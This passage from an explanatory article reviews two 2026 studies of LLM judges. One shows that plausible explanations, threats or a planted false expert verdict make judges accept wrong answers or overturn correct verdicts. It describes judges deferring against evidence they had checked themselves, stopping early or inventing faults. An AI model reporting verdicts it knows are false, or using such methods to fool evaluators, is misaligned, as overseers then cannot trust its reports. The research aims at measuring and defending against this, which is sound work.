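| More lenient | 50% | 2% | 74% | 2 | −1 |
| Less discerning | 69% | 31% | 69% | 1 | 0 |

Accuracy falls for both changed judges, so it can't show which fault a judge has.

### Plausible explanations for wrong answers

*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to 14 judges that process both images and text. Each judge received an image, a question and a proposed answer, and had to accept or reject the answer. Sometimes the answer came with an explanation of 80 to 100 words. For example, a chart of crashes on Mill Road might have its tallest bar in June. The proposed answer to "Which month had the most crashes?" is May, and the explanation is that crashes climb through the spring and peak in May. A judge could detect the error by checking the chart.

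| Text added to the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Change in c | Change in d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% | | |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% | −0.39 | +0.04 |
| Reasoning written along with the answer | 28.6% | 11.7% | −0.45 | +0.09 |
| Deliberately persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% | −0.39 | +0.06 |
| Generic text that fits any question | 45.5% | 25.1% | +0.08 | +0.02 |
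| Explanation from another question | 74.5% | 54.0% | +0.95 | +0.05 |

Plausible explanations made the judges more lenient but did not clearly change how well they told right from wrong. A small change is still possible, because the 95% interval for d′ with a plain justification runs from −0.16 to +0.26.

Average accuracy fell by less than two points, because accepting more right answers offset much of the loss from accepting more wrong ones. The effect of leniency on accuracy therefore depends on how many of the answers are wrong. At the average rates with a plain justification, accuracy would fall from 46% to 35% if nine in ten answers were wrong, and rise from 73% to 82% if nine in ten were right.

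Cai and colleagues tried 41 persuasion techniques, and those that added more rhetoric didn't mislead the judges more. Threats lowered the judges' rejection rate for wrong answers by 15.2 points, and densely packed information lowered it by 14.4. Generic text had little effect, while an explanation borrowed from another question made the judges much stricter. These judges evidently noticed whether an explanation supported the answer, which is part of its substance, but often failed to check the explanation against the image.

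The judges often had the ability to check the answers. They got 93% of a set of easy questions right on their own, but persuasive arguments still lowered the share of wrong answers they rejected on that set from 84% to 77%.

The effect varied a lot between judges. When wrong answers came with an explanation, the eight open models rejected them about 20 points less often, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna didn't become more lenient. Cai and colleagues ran the Gemini and GPT models at their lowest reasoning settings, so these models might be better at resisting wrong explanations in normal use.

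The same formulas help explain the Covid results, if agreeing with the consultant counts as accepting its answer. Consultants mostly made people more willing to agree, lowering c from about 0 to −0.66 while raising d′ only from 0.58 to 0.67. Debate made people better at telling true claims from false ones, raising d′ from 0.67 to about 1.05, assuming that they judged true and false claims equally well.

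### Judges that can inspect the evidence

Being able to look up the facts might help a judge resist a wrong adviser. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested this with LLM judges that had to decide whether an AI agent had completed a task, such as fixing a program. The judges could read a full record of the agent's work and, depending on the task, run code, query databases or search the web. The researchers then added one sentence to the judge's instructions, claiming that an expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict to the one the judge had given without that sentence.

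In one example, an agent had to copy 200 customer records into a database. Without the added sentence, the judge found all 200 records and answered that the agent had succeeded, with a stated confidence of 0.99. With the sentence, the judge again found them all and wrote that the evidence strongly indicated success, but it deferred to the expert and answered that the agent had failed, with a stated confidence of 0.70.

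Across four judges and five sets of tasks, a false expert verdict overturned an average of 31% of the judges' right verdicts. The rate ranged from 3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on software fixes to 77% for Qwen3 235B on databases (36 of 47 verdicts). Even a hedged remark from someone who had only skimmed the work overturned 11%. A correct expert verdict could also help, as the study's counts show when combined over all the tasks:

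| Judge | Right verdicts overturned by a false expert verdict | Wrong verdicts corrected by a true expert verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 38% | 65% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 28% | 42% |
| Qwen3 235B | 24% | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11% | 33% |

All four judges followed the expert more readily when the expert was right, so the evidence had some influence. But part of this gap may arise because a judge is probably less sure of the verdicts it gets wrong, and uncertain verdicts are easier to change.

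Without an expert verdict, Opus 4.7 was the most accurate of the four judges (76%), but it was also the most easily misled. In both Claude models, about 70% of the harmful changes resembled the database example, where the judge reached the right conclusion and then deferred. The other two judges more often stopped looking early or invented a fault. These figures come from three LLMs that compared each pair of verdicts, with Opus 4.7 itself breaking ties.

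Brown and colleagues also found that the two Claude models changed their verdicts more often when they investigated longer. They take this as a sign that telling a judge to look harder won't help. But a judge may investigate longer because the evidence contradicts the expert or the case is difficult, so the extra work may not cause the errors.

Deferring to an expert can be reasonable, since the expert may know something the judge can't see, such as the result of a hidden test. Deferring is harder to defend when the judge has counted the records itself.

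Wording also mattered. In a separate test, Sonnet 4.6 was given a list of possible faults and an automated checker's claim that the agent's work contained all of them. The judge reported 62% of the faults it hadn't reported before when the claim included the word "definitely", and 22% when it included "possibly". This is some of the clearest evidence that confident wording sways a judge, although "definitely" and "possibly" also differ in substance.

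The best defence was a one-line warning that earlier reviews might be unreliable. With the warning, false expert verdicts overturned 5% of Sonnet 4.6's right verdicts, down from 18%, averaged over the five sets of tasks. But true expert verdicts also corrected fewer of its wrong verdicts, 12% instead of 30%. The warning made the judge more sceptical of all expert verdicts but hardly better at telling true ones from false ones. If following the expert counts as acceptance, c (reluctance to accept) roughly doubled, from 0.7 to 1.4, while d′ (ability to tell true from false) barely changed, from 0.4 to 0.5.
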